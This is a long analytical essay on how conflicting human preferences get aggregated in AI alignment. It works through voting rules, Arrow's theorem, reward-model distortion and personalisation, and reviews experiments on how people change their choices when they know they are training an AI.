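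In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes to the Model Spec since the first version in 2024. Anyone at the company can propose a revision, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Training can lag behind the text, and a trained model can behave in ways that depart from it. A participant's ranking therefore affects a chatbot only after a researcher or a model has inferred a rule from it, staff have approved the rule, and the chatbot has learned it in training.

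In Coyne's scheme, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. This arrangement is defensible, because 1,000 readers of English could hardly claim to govern a product for the whole world. It would be misleading only if OpenAI then said that the public had made the decision. Coyne warns that such claims can appear to shift responsibility for harm onto annotators when the developer has kept most of the control.

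Anthropic has tested a method called Collective Constitutional AI, which gives the public a larger part by having people from outside the company choose the principles that a language model applies when it compares replies. Coyne describes this as extending the judgement of a representative group instead of the designers'. The developer still recruits the group and decides how to combine its suggestions. The language model also has to interpret words such as "harmful", and it learned their meaning from an enormous body of text whose writers never agreed to take part.

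### A separate model for each user

Gârbacea argues that developers should let each user supply the preferences for their own assistant instead of looking for one sample to represent everyone. The argument starts from the fact that many disagreements between annotators are not errors. If a beginner wants a technical idea explained through an everyday comparison and an expert wants the equation, a model that compromises between them may suit neither.

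The more ways people differ, the more of them a model will serve badly by following the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer direct answers to cautious ones, 60 per cent prefer informal language and 60 per cent prefer short replies. If these preferences are independent, only about 22 per cent of users are in the majority on all three. A model that follows the majority on each preference will disappoint the other 78 per cent in at least one respect, and about 6 per cent in all three.

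Personalisation would help these people without making anyone else's assistant worse. It also respects their right to decide how they receive information, and it reduces the influence of the wealthy, English-speaking populations that supply much of the data. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over ordinary models on LaMP, a test of personalised language tasks. These results are good evidence that personalisation works on tasks designed to call for it, but they do not show how much ordinary users would benefit.

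Gârbacea has reasonable answers to several practical objections. Developers don't need to train a complete model for each person, because they can attach a small set of adjustments to a shared one, and a single processor can serve thousands of these sets. Most users may be content with what they have, but they have never tried the alternative, and high average satisfaction can hide a dissatisfied minority. People's preferences change, but their expertise and taste in style are fairly stable.

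That last answer is less convincing for moral choices. In the repeated kidney surveys, models trained on one person's answers made considerably more errors when that person's answers were unstable. An assistant that learns only from such a person can't use other people's answers to correct for the instability.

For tone and length, these objections seem manageable, and the case for personalisation is strong. But the case depends on who has standing. Baum points out that aligning a system with one individual is a form of social choice in which only that individual has standing. This is harmless when a user asks for a poem about a goldfish, because the result affects only the user.

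### When a stranger bears the cost

Suppose a delivery company owes a joint refund to two customers who have never met. One of them has an assistant, and the company lets the assistant choose between two settlements: £8 for the user and £2 for the stranger, or £7 for the user and £5 for the stranger. The stranger has never used the assistant or rated any of its replies.

As in the earlier dictator example, the user prefers the second settlement if their weight on the stranger's payoff is above 1/4. Among the Swiss students whom Bruhin and colleagues studied, only the strong altruists, about 40 per cent, had an average weight above that. If every student had the average weight for their group, and every assistant copied its user perfectly, the stranger would get £5 from 40 per cent of assistants and £2 from the rest, or £3.20 on average.

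Although the assistants have learned their users' preferences without error, how much the stranger receives still depends on whose assistant is choosing. Personalisation can now help the user at the stranger's expense, because a better fit with an ungenerous user costs the stranger £3.

Returning to a single model for everyone would not help the stranger either. If the developer pooled the students' choices and followed the majority, every assistant would choose the first settlement, and the stranger would always get £2. Pooling makes things worse here because everyone in the pool chose from the user's position. Adding more users' choices would not give the stranger any standing.

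The answer changes if the developer asks people who might be on either side. Someone who expects to be the user half the time and the stranger half the time will average £5 under the first settlement and £6 under the second, so even a purely selfish person would prefer the second. In practice the chances are probably not equal, because people who can afford an assistant will more often be the user and people who cannot will more often be the stranger. Asking users to imagine being the stranger is therefore no substitute for asking the people who usually are.

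The argument that an assistant ought to be loyal to its user has some force, but here the refund belongs to both customers and the stranger has no representative. Nobody expects a lawyer to give equal weight to the other side, but that loyalty is easier to accept when the other side has a lawyer too. People may also be as ungenerous as they like with their own money, and the stranger would have little claim to the money if the user had earned it alone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, note that people may see a recipient as less deserving when the person dividing the money has worked for it.

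### Shared rules, or a say for the stranger

Gârbacea anticipates part of this problem and proposes limits on personalisation. Users may adjust behaviour that mainly affects themselves, such as tone and level of detail. Behaviour that affects others must stay the same for everyone, including factual accuracy, safety and the handling of content that harms third parties.

How much this protects the stranger depends on how broadly it is read. If it covers only serious harm, the stingy settlement is allowed, because receiving £2 instead of £5 is hardly serious harm. OpenAI's approach illustrates the narrow reading. It has few unbreakable rules and describes them as mostly prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order in which its models follow instructions. A lawful but mean division of a refund does not obviously fall under any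 of these. Most everyday decisions between people also have small stakes for each stranger, but the total across millions of conversations is large.

On the broad reading, any effect on another person counts, and every assistant must divide the refund by the same rule. The stranger's share then does not depend on whose assistant they meet. But the rule could still be a bad one, and someone has to write it. Gârbacea suggests public deliberation and procedures for challenging the limits, comparing this to how legal systems make rules for people who disagree. This again raises the question of who takes part.

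A developer could begin with what the public considers acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou ran two experiments with representative samples from Britain and the United States, asking 2,658 people in total how socially appropriate various divisions of money would be. In the first, 1,153 British participants judged all eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half read that a person was dividing the money, and half that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a 50 pence bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared standard instead of their private opinion. They had no stake in the division itself.

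Participants judged offers from a language model less appropriate than the same offers from a person, although the most common response did not change. In the ultimatum game, they considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person, but they did not object more when a machine rejected an offer than when a person did. These results are evidence against the view that an assistant may do whatever its user would have done. However, they concern small sums in artificial games, and what people judge appropriate can differ from what they accept once their own money is involved.

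On Coyne's scheme, such a survey is evidence of a community's standards. It gives the stranger some protection, because the respondents are not speaking for the user, but it does not give the stranger a vote. The more demanding reply is to extend standing to everyone the decision affects. Baum's remark that people may deserve a say in decisions that affect them rests on the same principle.

That principle can be hard to apply. A self-driving car's emissions affect the whole world, including people who will live long after the car is scrapped, and nobody can survey them all. Treating everyone equally might also let the majority outweigh the few who bear most of the burden. The legal requirement of a sufficient connection suggests a workable limit, in which people get a say when a decision affects them substantially. A developer would still have to decide what counts as substantial, and could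 abuse that discretion by choosing a threshold that favors its allies.

The refund case is easier to handle. The assistant cannot consult each stranger before every settlement, but a developer can recruit people who have been subject to such decisions and include their choices in the training data. Similarly, developers could include patients on the waiting list for the kidney exchange, as the researchers recommended. For the quarrel, they could ask people how they would want a chatbot to advise a neighbour who was complaining about them.

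These people would have their own interests. Someone in the stranger's position has an obvious reason to choose the settlement that pays £5, and most of the students, in the user's position, would have chosen the one that pays £2. Both sets of choices may be sincere and stable, but the assistant can carry out only one settlement.

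## How conflicting choices become one rule

A developer who includes everyone with a claim still has to combine their conflicting choices into one rule. Engineers usually pool the comparisons and fit a single reward model, with no explicit step for resolving disagreements. The resolution depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

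### Fitted scores as votes

Suppose a developer is training an assistant to advise towns on handing out fuel vouchers in a cold winter. A town can give every household an equal share, give most to the households in greatest need, or serve whoever applies first. Of the annotators, 60 per cent rank equal shares over need over first-come, and 40 per cent rank need over first-come over equal shares. All of them answer sincerely, and the developer shows every pair equally often. The policies then win these shares of their comparisons:

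| | Against equal shares | Against need | Against first-come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Need | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| First-come | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results gives strengths of 1.00 for need, 0.74 for equal shares and 0.21 for first-come. The assistant will therefore recommend need, although most annotators prefer equal shares to it. The model predicts that need will beat equal shares 58 per cent of the time, but in the data it did so 40 per cent of the time.

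The prediction is poor because one score per policy cannot reproduce all three proportions. The best fit matches each policy's total instead. Need's predicted win rates are 0.58 against equal shares and 0.82 against first-come, which add up to the table's total of 1.4. If a policy's predicted total were too low or too high, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted total, the policy with the most wins gets the highest score.

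This is a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. A hundred annotators would give 120 points to equal shares, 140 to need and 40 to first-come, which are the totals in the table multiplied by a hundred.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry fitting combines all differences caused by hidden context according to the Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a separate, unrestricted score for each option. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace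 the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on paired comparisons before Bradley and Terry.

Later training can magnify a small lead. This training penalises the assistant for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, it multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(score ÷ penalty weight) and rescales the results to add up to one. An assistant that starts out equally likely to recommend each policy will recommend need 51 per cent of the time if the penalty weight is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is 0.1.

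The outcome also depends on how the developer stores the answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Equal shares wins two contests, need wins one and first-come wins none, so the same annotators would now produce an assistant that recommends equal shares.

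### The dropped option

Now suppose the developer decides that first-come is a poor policy and removes it from the comparisons. Only need and equal shares remain, and equal shares wins 60 to 40. The assistant switches from need to equal shares, although no annotator has changed their mind. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows the same reversal with five voters and three colours.

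The original result can be defended on the grounds that need is everyone's first or second choice, whereas 40 per cent of the annotators put equal shares last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable options over those with a narrow majority, and note the usual criticism that this rewards blandness. On this view, first-come matters to the choice between need and equal shares because it shows how low the minority ranks equal shares.

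Whoever selects the comparisons can change the result without changing anyone's opinion, because how far down an option comes depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the developer replaces first-come with a raffle, which the majority ranks between equal shares and need and the minority ranks last. Equal shares then beats need by 1.6 to 0.8. Including several wordings of one option can also change the result, and language models often generate the same answer in several forms. If the original list contains equal shares in four wordings that annotators like equally well, each wording totals 2.7 against 2.6 for need, and equal shares is back in first place.

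### How strongly people feel

A ranking shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. In two hypothetical towns, Ashton and Barton, residents rank the policies exactly as the annotators did. The numbers below show how much each policy is worth to the residents.

| | Equal shares | Need | First-come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton, 60% majority | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ashton, 40% minority | 0 | 10 | 9 |
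| **Ashton, average** | **6** | **9.4** | **3.6** |
| Barton, 60% majority | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Barton, 40% minority | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Barton, average** | **6** | **1.4** | **0.4** |

If people always choose what they prefer, the two towns produce identical comparisons, even though need has the highest average utility in Ashton and equal shares has a far higher average than need in Barton. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no learning algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited comparisons. In Barton, a majority prefers the policy with the higher average in every pair, but Borda still ranks need first.

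Real choices contain a little more information, because people who find two options nearly equal sometimes pick the one they like slightly less. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this helps. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

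Their model puts every utility between 0 and 1 and gives each person a logistic choice rule like the one described earlier, with consistency k. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

With k = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time. The formula then gives 2.5, so the best possible method may deliver only 40 per cent of the achievable average.

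A population of the kind used in the proof shows why. About 20 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With k = 5, the minority picks the special option almost every time, while the majority, whose preference is weak, rejects it only 62 per cent of the time. Every comparison comes out at 50–50, so nothing in the pooled data distinguishes the special option, even though it is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others is worth 0.08. A person with a strong preference can do no more than choose the same way every time, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference does not change the data.

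Borda's distortion is higher than this minimum, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the square of the formula's value, or about 6.4 for k = 5. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model can increase the distortion, because training may then have to choose between two options whose scores the fit got wrong. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with k, and with some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper limit. These are worst-case results and do not show how much welfare a typical chatbot loses.

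If each person answers several questions, a developer who keeps each person's answers together could look for patterns that identify people with strong preferences. Pooling anonymous comparisons discards the information about which answers came from the same person.

### Majorities and unanimity

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge the fitting procedure by two conditions from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions:

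- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the final ranking places it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the final ranking is that one.

The voucher example breaks the majority condition. The majority prefers equal shares to both need and first-come, and need to first-come, so equal shares should rank first, but the fitted scores don't rank it first. The example does satisfy Pareto optimality, since everyone prefers need to first-come and the fitted scores also rank need higher. Borda always satisfies Pareto optimality when each option has its own score.

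A chatbot has too many possible replies for that, so a reward model calculates scores from features of the reply. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the standard procedure can violate both conditions. A simplified version of their proof uses three replies with two features each, scored (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A 60 per cent majority values both features equally and ranks the replies in the order listed. The minority dislikes the first feature, ignores the second and ranks the replies in reverse. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so the best fit spaces the three reward scores evenly, which requires giving the second feature a weight of zero.

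Suppose we add a near-copy of each reply, and the copy of (0, 0) is (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers this copy because it gains more of the second feature than it loses of the first, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first. The fitted model still gives the first feature a positive weight and the second almost none, so it scores the copy lower. Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards the original, even though everyone prefers the copy.

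Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the problem persists for two more flexible kinds of model, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. They also show that better data can restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums if the comparisons are all the same size and cover all directions in the feature space evenly, which is an idealisation. They point out that unanimity is rare among many annotators. Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one reply is better on all of them.

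Ge and colleagues propose a replacement based on the Copeland rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the options that the reward model can place there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other options by majority vote. Its drawback is that it treats a 51–49 majority the same as a 99–1 majority.

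### Arrow's theorem

Some conflict between reasonable conditions is unavoidable. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. All the rankings must be complete, so that they compare every pair, and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. With three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

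1. **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A strictly above B.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
4. **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

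Majority voting on each pair does not always produce a consistent ranking, because the majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one third of annotators rank equal shares over need over first-come, another third rank need over first-come over equal shares, and the rest rank first-come over equal shares over need. Two-thirds then prefer equal shares to need, two-thirds prefer need to first-come, and two-thirds prefer first-come to equal shares.

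Designers can give up independence, as Borda does, and accept that the list of options affects the outcome. Or they can restrict the domain if people's disagreements have a suitable structure. For example, majority voting cannot produce a cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. The original voucher rankings fit this pattern, with need in the middle, so the assistant overruled the majority because it used Borda, not because Arrow's theorem made that unavoidable.

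Dictatorship is acceptable for matters that affect only one person, such as the tone of that person's assistant, but not for dividing a town's vouchers. Few designers would knowingly give up the Pareto condition, although a restricted reward model can violate it by accident.

A designer can also leave Arrow's framework. One way is to collect data on how strongly people feel, which requires some way of comparing one person's gains with another's. Another is to let the system choose at random instead of producing a ranking.

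### What the alternatives cost

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. An assistant trained this way that had to recommend one policy would recommend need in both towns. In Ashton, the worst-off group would then get 9 points, whereas either of the other policies would leave some group with nothing. In Barton, each member of the minority would gain 2 points but each member of the majority would lose 9, and the average would fall from 6 to 1.4.

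The method also needs a separate reward function for each group, and the developer must be able to compare the groups' scores. A developer who does not know who belongs to which group has to infer the groups from patterns in the comparisons. Those requirements can be worth meeting. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), a single pooled model produced lower average welfare, both overall and among the worst-off 30 per cent, than models fitted to groups of similar users. However, a town with one supply of vouchers cannot divide it by need for some residents and equally for others.

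Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score, without sorting people into groups. In the voucher example, such a model can match all three proportions almost exactly by giving equal shares a slightly higher mean than need and a much wider spread. A developer who maximises the mean would then choose equal shares, while one who avoids options with a low worst case would choose need. The model shows the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

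The researchers tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so for 25 per cent of the prompts. The two distributional models did so for 31 and 32 per cent when the researchers used their mean scores, but for 20 and 13 per cent when they used the first percentile of each distribution. With the first percentile, the models were still nearly as accurate as the ordinary one at judging helpfulness. Relying on the lowest scores suits harmful requests, where a refusal does little harm, but in a dispute over vouchers it gives a near-veto to whoever objects most. The spread in scores may also come from careless answers rather than a real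 conflict of values.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, in which the system picks options at random with calculated probabilities. Imagine a game in which two players each name a policy, and the player whose policy has majority support wins points equal to the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. In the voucher example, it always picks equal shares, whether or not first-come is an option. In the circular example, it picks each policy a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates such lotteries, and Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion their formula allows.

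The lottery's weakness is its treatment of minorities. Equal shares would still receive all the probability with 51 per cent support, and Ashton would get an average of 6 when 9.4 was available. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the welfare guarantee covers the population as a whole but not groups within it. When the lottery mixes policies, chance decides which one applies, so two households in the same position may receive different amounts.

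### When people mostly agree

It is largely true that these examples are contrived and that pooling is harmless when people mostly agree. In the voucher example, Borda and majority rule choose different options only when the larger group has between half and two-thirds of the annotators. With 90 per cent of annotators on one side, equal shares wins the Borda count by 1.8 to 1.1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank the options by average utility if individuals' departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every option. This assumption reasonably describes annotators who misjudge the clarity of a reply in different ways.

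Counting everyone's choices equally is a poor guide to the average benefit when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information lowers each well-off user's benefit by 1 point and raises each poorer user's by 50. If 95 per cent of users are well off, they outvote the others by 19 to 1, but including the information raises the average benefit by 1.55 points. Weighting choices by strength of feeling could correct this, but a system that gave full weight to the strongest feelings would serve whoever held the most extreme views.

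Developers can check how much people disagree rather than assume they agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the distributional method to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the replies and how much from hidden context. In one version, the replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the researchers combined the two. This check would show little sign of a problem in the grant example, where only one answer in twenty goes against the majority.

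## How people choose when they know they are teaching a machine

The voting rules in the voucher example all assumed the annotators answered sincerely. But someone who knows a system will learn from their choice has to consider both what they get now and what the system will do later. For example, a customer who would normally accept a poor refund might refuse it if they knew the company's software was learning how little customers will take.

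Studies using the ultimatum and dictator games seem to conflict on whether people will teach a machine to be fair when only strangers would benefit.

### Refusing money to teach fairness

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants play the responder in the ultimatum game. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In each of 24 rounds, participants received an offer of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The proposer was an AI in half of the rounds and another person in the other half.

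In the first experiment, 110 participants read that their answers would train an AI and that they would face it in a later session. A webcam icon reminded them of the training in every round. The 103 people in the control group read nothing about training. Those who knew about the training accepted fewer unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group and about as many fair ones. Whether the offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

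These participants may have been acting for their own later benefit, since the later session promised a bonus three times as large. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who were told that only others would encounter the AI. They refused unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to encounter it themselves, and both groups refused unfair offers more often than the 101 controls. This time the two training groups also refused fair offers more often than the controls, probably because they were less willing to accept $4.

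The reported test statistics imply that knowing about the training lowered acceptance of unfair offers by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. Psychologists usually call effects of this size small to moderate. Refusing also cost participants little, because the researchers paid them only 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 therefore cost at most 15 cents. If every amount came up equally often, someone who refused all the unfair offers gave up about 5 cents on average.

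*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which the shift appeared again. The researchers also invited participants back to play again and told them that this time their answers would not train anything. People who had trained the AI earlier kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though some participants may have wanted to be consistent or come to see refusal as the proper way to play. Under any of these explanations, a developer who collects supposedly ordinary choices from experienced annotators may be recording the after-effects of an earlier training job.

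### Intuition or calculation

The first experiments could not distinguish a wish for fairness from a quick, angry reaction to a low offer. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news report about the 2024 paper. In the report, Kool suggested that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

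In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool instead had the AI learn to act as the responder, answering proposals that the participants or other people would make in a later session. A participant who cares only about money then has two reasons to accept a low offer, because accepting earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers. A participant who later proposes a split can keep $8 if the AI has learned to accept $2, but only $6 if it has learned to refuse anything below $4.

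Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The rejections are good evidence that participants were not calculating how to earn the most, but weaker evidence that they were not deliberating, because someone who had thought at length and wanted machines to reject unfair offers would also have refused.

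### Thirty choices that trained an algorithm

Klockmann and colleagues studied 161 students at Goethe University Frankfurt who, as dictators, chose how to divide money between themselves and a receiver. Dictators and receivers first did the same tedious task to earn their points, so neither had a better claim to the money. Each dictator then chose 30 times between two divisions. The selfish option always paid the dictator at least as much as the other option.

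A random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned from these 30 choices and made a 31st on the dictator's behalf. The researchers paid each pair for one randomly selected choice by the dictator and for the algorithm's choice, so the algorithm's one choice counted as much toward their pay as the dictator's 30 combined.

Every dictator knew about the training. The five groups differed in whom the algorithm's decisions would affect and in whether the dictator might end up with the receiver's payoff. The last column of the table covers only choices where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

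| Who received what the algorithm decided | Dictators | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current pair (baseline) | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The current pair and a future pair of strangers | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, with the current pair sharing in the future pair's payoffs | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but the dictator might get the future receiver's share | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
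| The current pair, but the dictator might get the receiver's payoff | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Telling dictators that their choices would also affect strangers made no detectable difference. Paying each dictator half of what the future dictator received from the algorithm, and each receiver half of what the future receiver got, also had no detectable effect. When the researchers added a 50 per cent chance of swapping these extra payments between dictator and receiver, selfish choices fell by 14 percentage points.

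The swap imitates the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. The dictators were only partly behind the veil, because they knew they were the dictator in the current pair and were uncertain only about the extra payment.

Even a selfish person would become somewhat more generous under these conditions. If the algorithm copies a dictator's choice, the dictator receives their own payoff twice, once from the choice and once from the algorithm, plus half of either their own or the receiver's payoff with equal probability. On average the total is:

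2 × own payoff + 1/4 × (own payoff + other's payoff)

The other person's payoff makes up a tenth of the total weight, so a purely selfish dictator would behave like someone with w = 0.1 in the earlier utility formula. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that such a dictator would pick the selfish option in 80 per cent of the games, but the dictators actually picked it in 58.7 per cent. For the last group in the table, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.25 and a prediction of 70 per cent, much closer to the observed 63.9 per cent.

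The calculation assumes that dictators care only about their average earnings. A cautious person might give up more than it predicts to avoid a very small payment, so some of the extra generosity could be self-protection. The experiment cannot show how much of it was concern for the receiver.

Whatever the motive, the algorithm would learn different weights depending on whether a swap was possible. When dictators shared in the future payoffs and no swap was possible, they put an estimated weight of 0.34 on the receiver's payoff when they were ahead and −0.04 when they were behind. With a possible swap, the weights rose to 0.51 and 0.25. In the earlier choice between (8, 2) and (5, 5), a system with the first set of weights would choose (8, 2), while one with the second would narrowly prefer the even split.

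When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so Klockmann and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The effect of adding the swap to the shared future payoffs remained significant at the 5 per cent level on all four of their measures. The difference between the two groups with a possible swap remained significant only under the more lenient correction, at the 10 per cent level, and only for choices with conflicting interests and for the weight when behind. The results are therefore good evidence that personal risk changed what dictators taught, but little evidence that affecting strangers added to its influence.

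The researchers do not directly compare the 58.7 per cent with the 70.3 per cent baseline. The standard errors they report imply that the gap is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

An exploratory analysis of decision times fits poorly with the idea that people teach fairness by intuition. Among dictators who shared in the future payoffs, those with the swap were more generous but also slower, taking 13.9 seconds per choice compared with 9.9 seconds for those without it. The slower group may have been thinking harder about the receiver, or just working out more complicated rules.

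### One teacher among a hundred

Each of these dictators was the only person training the algorithm that decided for their pair, whereas most real systems learn from many people. A person's pivotality is the share of influence their data has over a trained system. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) varied pivotality using the same 30 choices and the same baseline group of 34 dictators.

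In one new group, the algorithm learned from each dictator's choices and those of 99 earlier participants. These dictators chose the selfish option 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent in the baseline. In a second group, two dictators each supplied half of the data, and they chose selfishly 77.3 per cent of the time. In a third group, each dictator alone trained an algorithm that decided only for another pair, and these dictators chose selfishly 70.9 per cent of the time.

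Dictators in the third group, who taught only for another pair, had no influence over their own later payment, yet they were no more selfish than the baseline group. This suggests that dictators who supplied one hundredth of the data were not choosing selfishly to make up for having almost no influence over their later payment. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that diluting people's influence made them feel less responsible and gave them an excuse to be selfish.

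Most of the rise in selfish choices came from adding one other teacher. They rose by 7 percentage points when a dictator's share of the data fell from all to half, and by only 2 more when it fell from half to a hundredth, but the second rise was not significant. This fits the idea that people were looking for an excuse, since they need only one other teacher to share the blame.

The evidence for dilution is weaker than the evidence for the swap. After a Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, is applied to the three comparisons with the baseline, both dilution effects remain significant at the 5 per cent level for choices with conflicting interests, but neither does for all 30 choices. The two studies also share a baseline group of 34 people, and if those people happened to be unusually generous, the effect of dilution would look too large. This seems unlikely, because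 dictators who taught only for another pair made selfish choices at almost the same rate as those who taught for a future pair as well as their own.

Dictators who expected other people's data to make the algorithm selfish were more selfish themselves. For each additional selfish decision (out of three) they predicted, they chose selfishly about 9 percentage points more often. They may have been adjusting to what they expected from others, or selfish people may assume others are like them. Among dictators who supplied only 1% of the data, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant.

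The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025) by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, reaches the same conclusion about responsibility and adds that the resulting algorithmic models favour selfish decisions. If the effect occurs outside the laboratory, recruiting more people can make a dataset more representative but each contributor less generous. The effect should matter most when systems learn from choices in which people have something to gain, such as an assistant that copies how its users settle shared refunds. A paid annotator who compares two replies about someone else's quarrel gives up nothing by choosing the fairer one, and so has less need to use shared responsibility as an excuse.

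### Is concern for strangers enough?

The American responders gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would meet, whereas the German dictators did not change their choices when they learned that strangers would be affected. However, Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who did not, while Klockmann and colleagues compared only people who knew.

Among people who know they are teaching an AI, it seems to make little difference who will face it, and the German and American results agree on this. The German dictators who taught only for another pair behaved like those who taught for their own. The closest American comparison is between the two training groups, who refused unfair offers about equally often whether they or others would meet the AI.

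Neither German study included dictators who were unaware of any training, so awareness may already have made the baseline group more generous. One hint of this is that the sole teachers put a positive estimated weight on the receiver's payoff even when they had less than the receiver, which Klockmann and colleagues note is unusual. The estimate was slightly negative in the two diluted groups.

The German experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because each group had about 30 dictators, enough to detect only large differences. For choices with conflicting interests, the results for the group told about strangers are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in selfishness to a 15-point rise. A 10-point fall would be about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the effect of awareness in the first American experiment.

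The two games also require different things from a teacher. A responder who refuses an unfair offer punishes the proposer and teaches the machine something that helps other responders, whereas a dictator who teaches fairness has to give money away and make the machine less favourable to dictators. The German dictators became much more generous when they might get the receiver's share, which suggests that people teach fairness most readily when they can imagine themselves losing out. Neither team tested this by having the same people teach from both positions. Treiman and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result would hold in the dictator game.

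The amount of money at stake may also matter. Responders risked a few cents, while participants in the German session earned €13.17 on average, mostly from the dictators' and the algorithm's choices. Earlier studies have found that responders accept more unfair offers as the sums grow, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have changed their results. But the German dictators who faced a possible swap gave up larger amounts, so higher stakes alone do not eliminate generosity.

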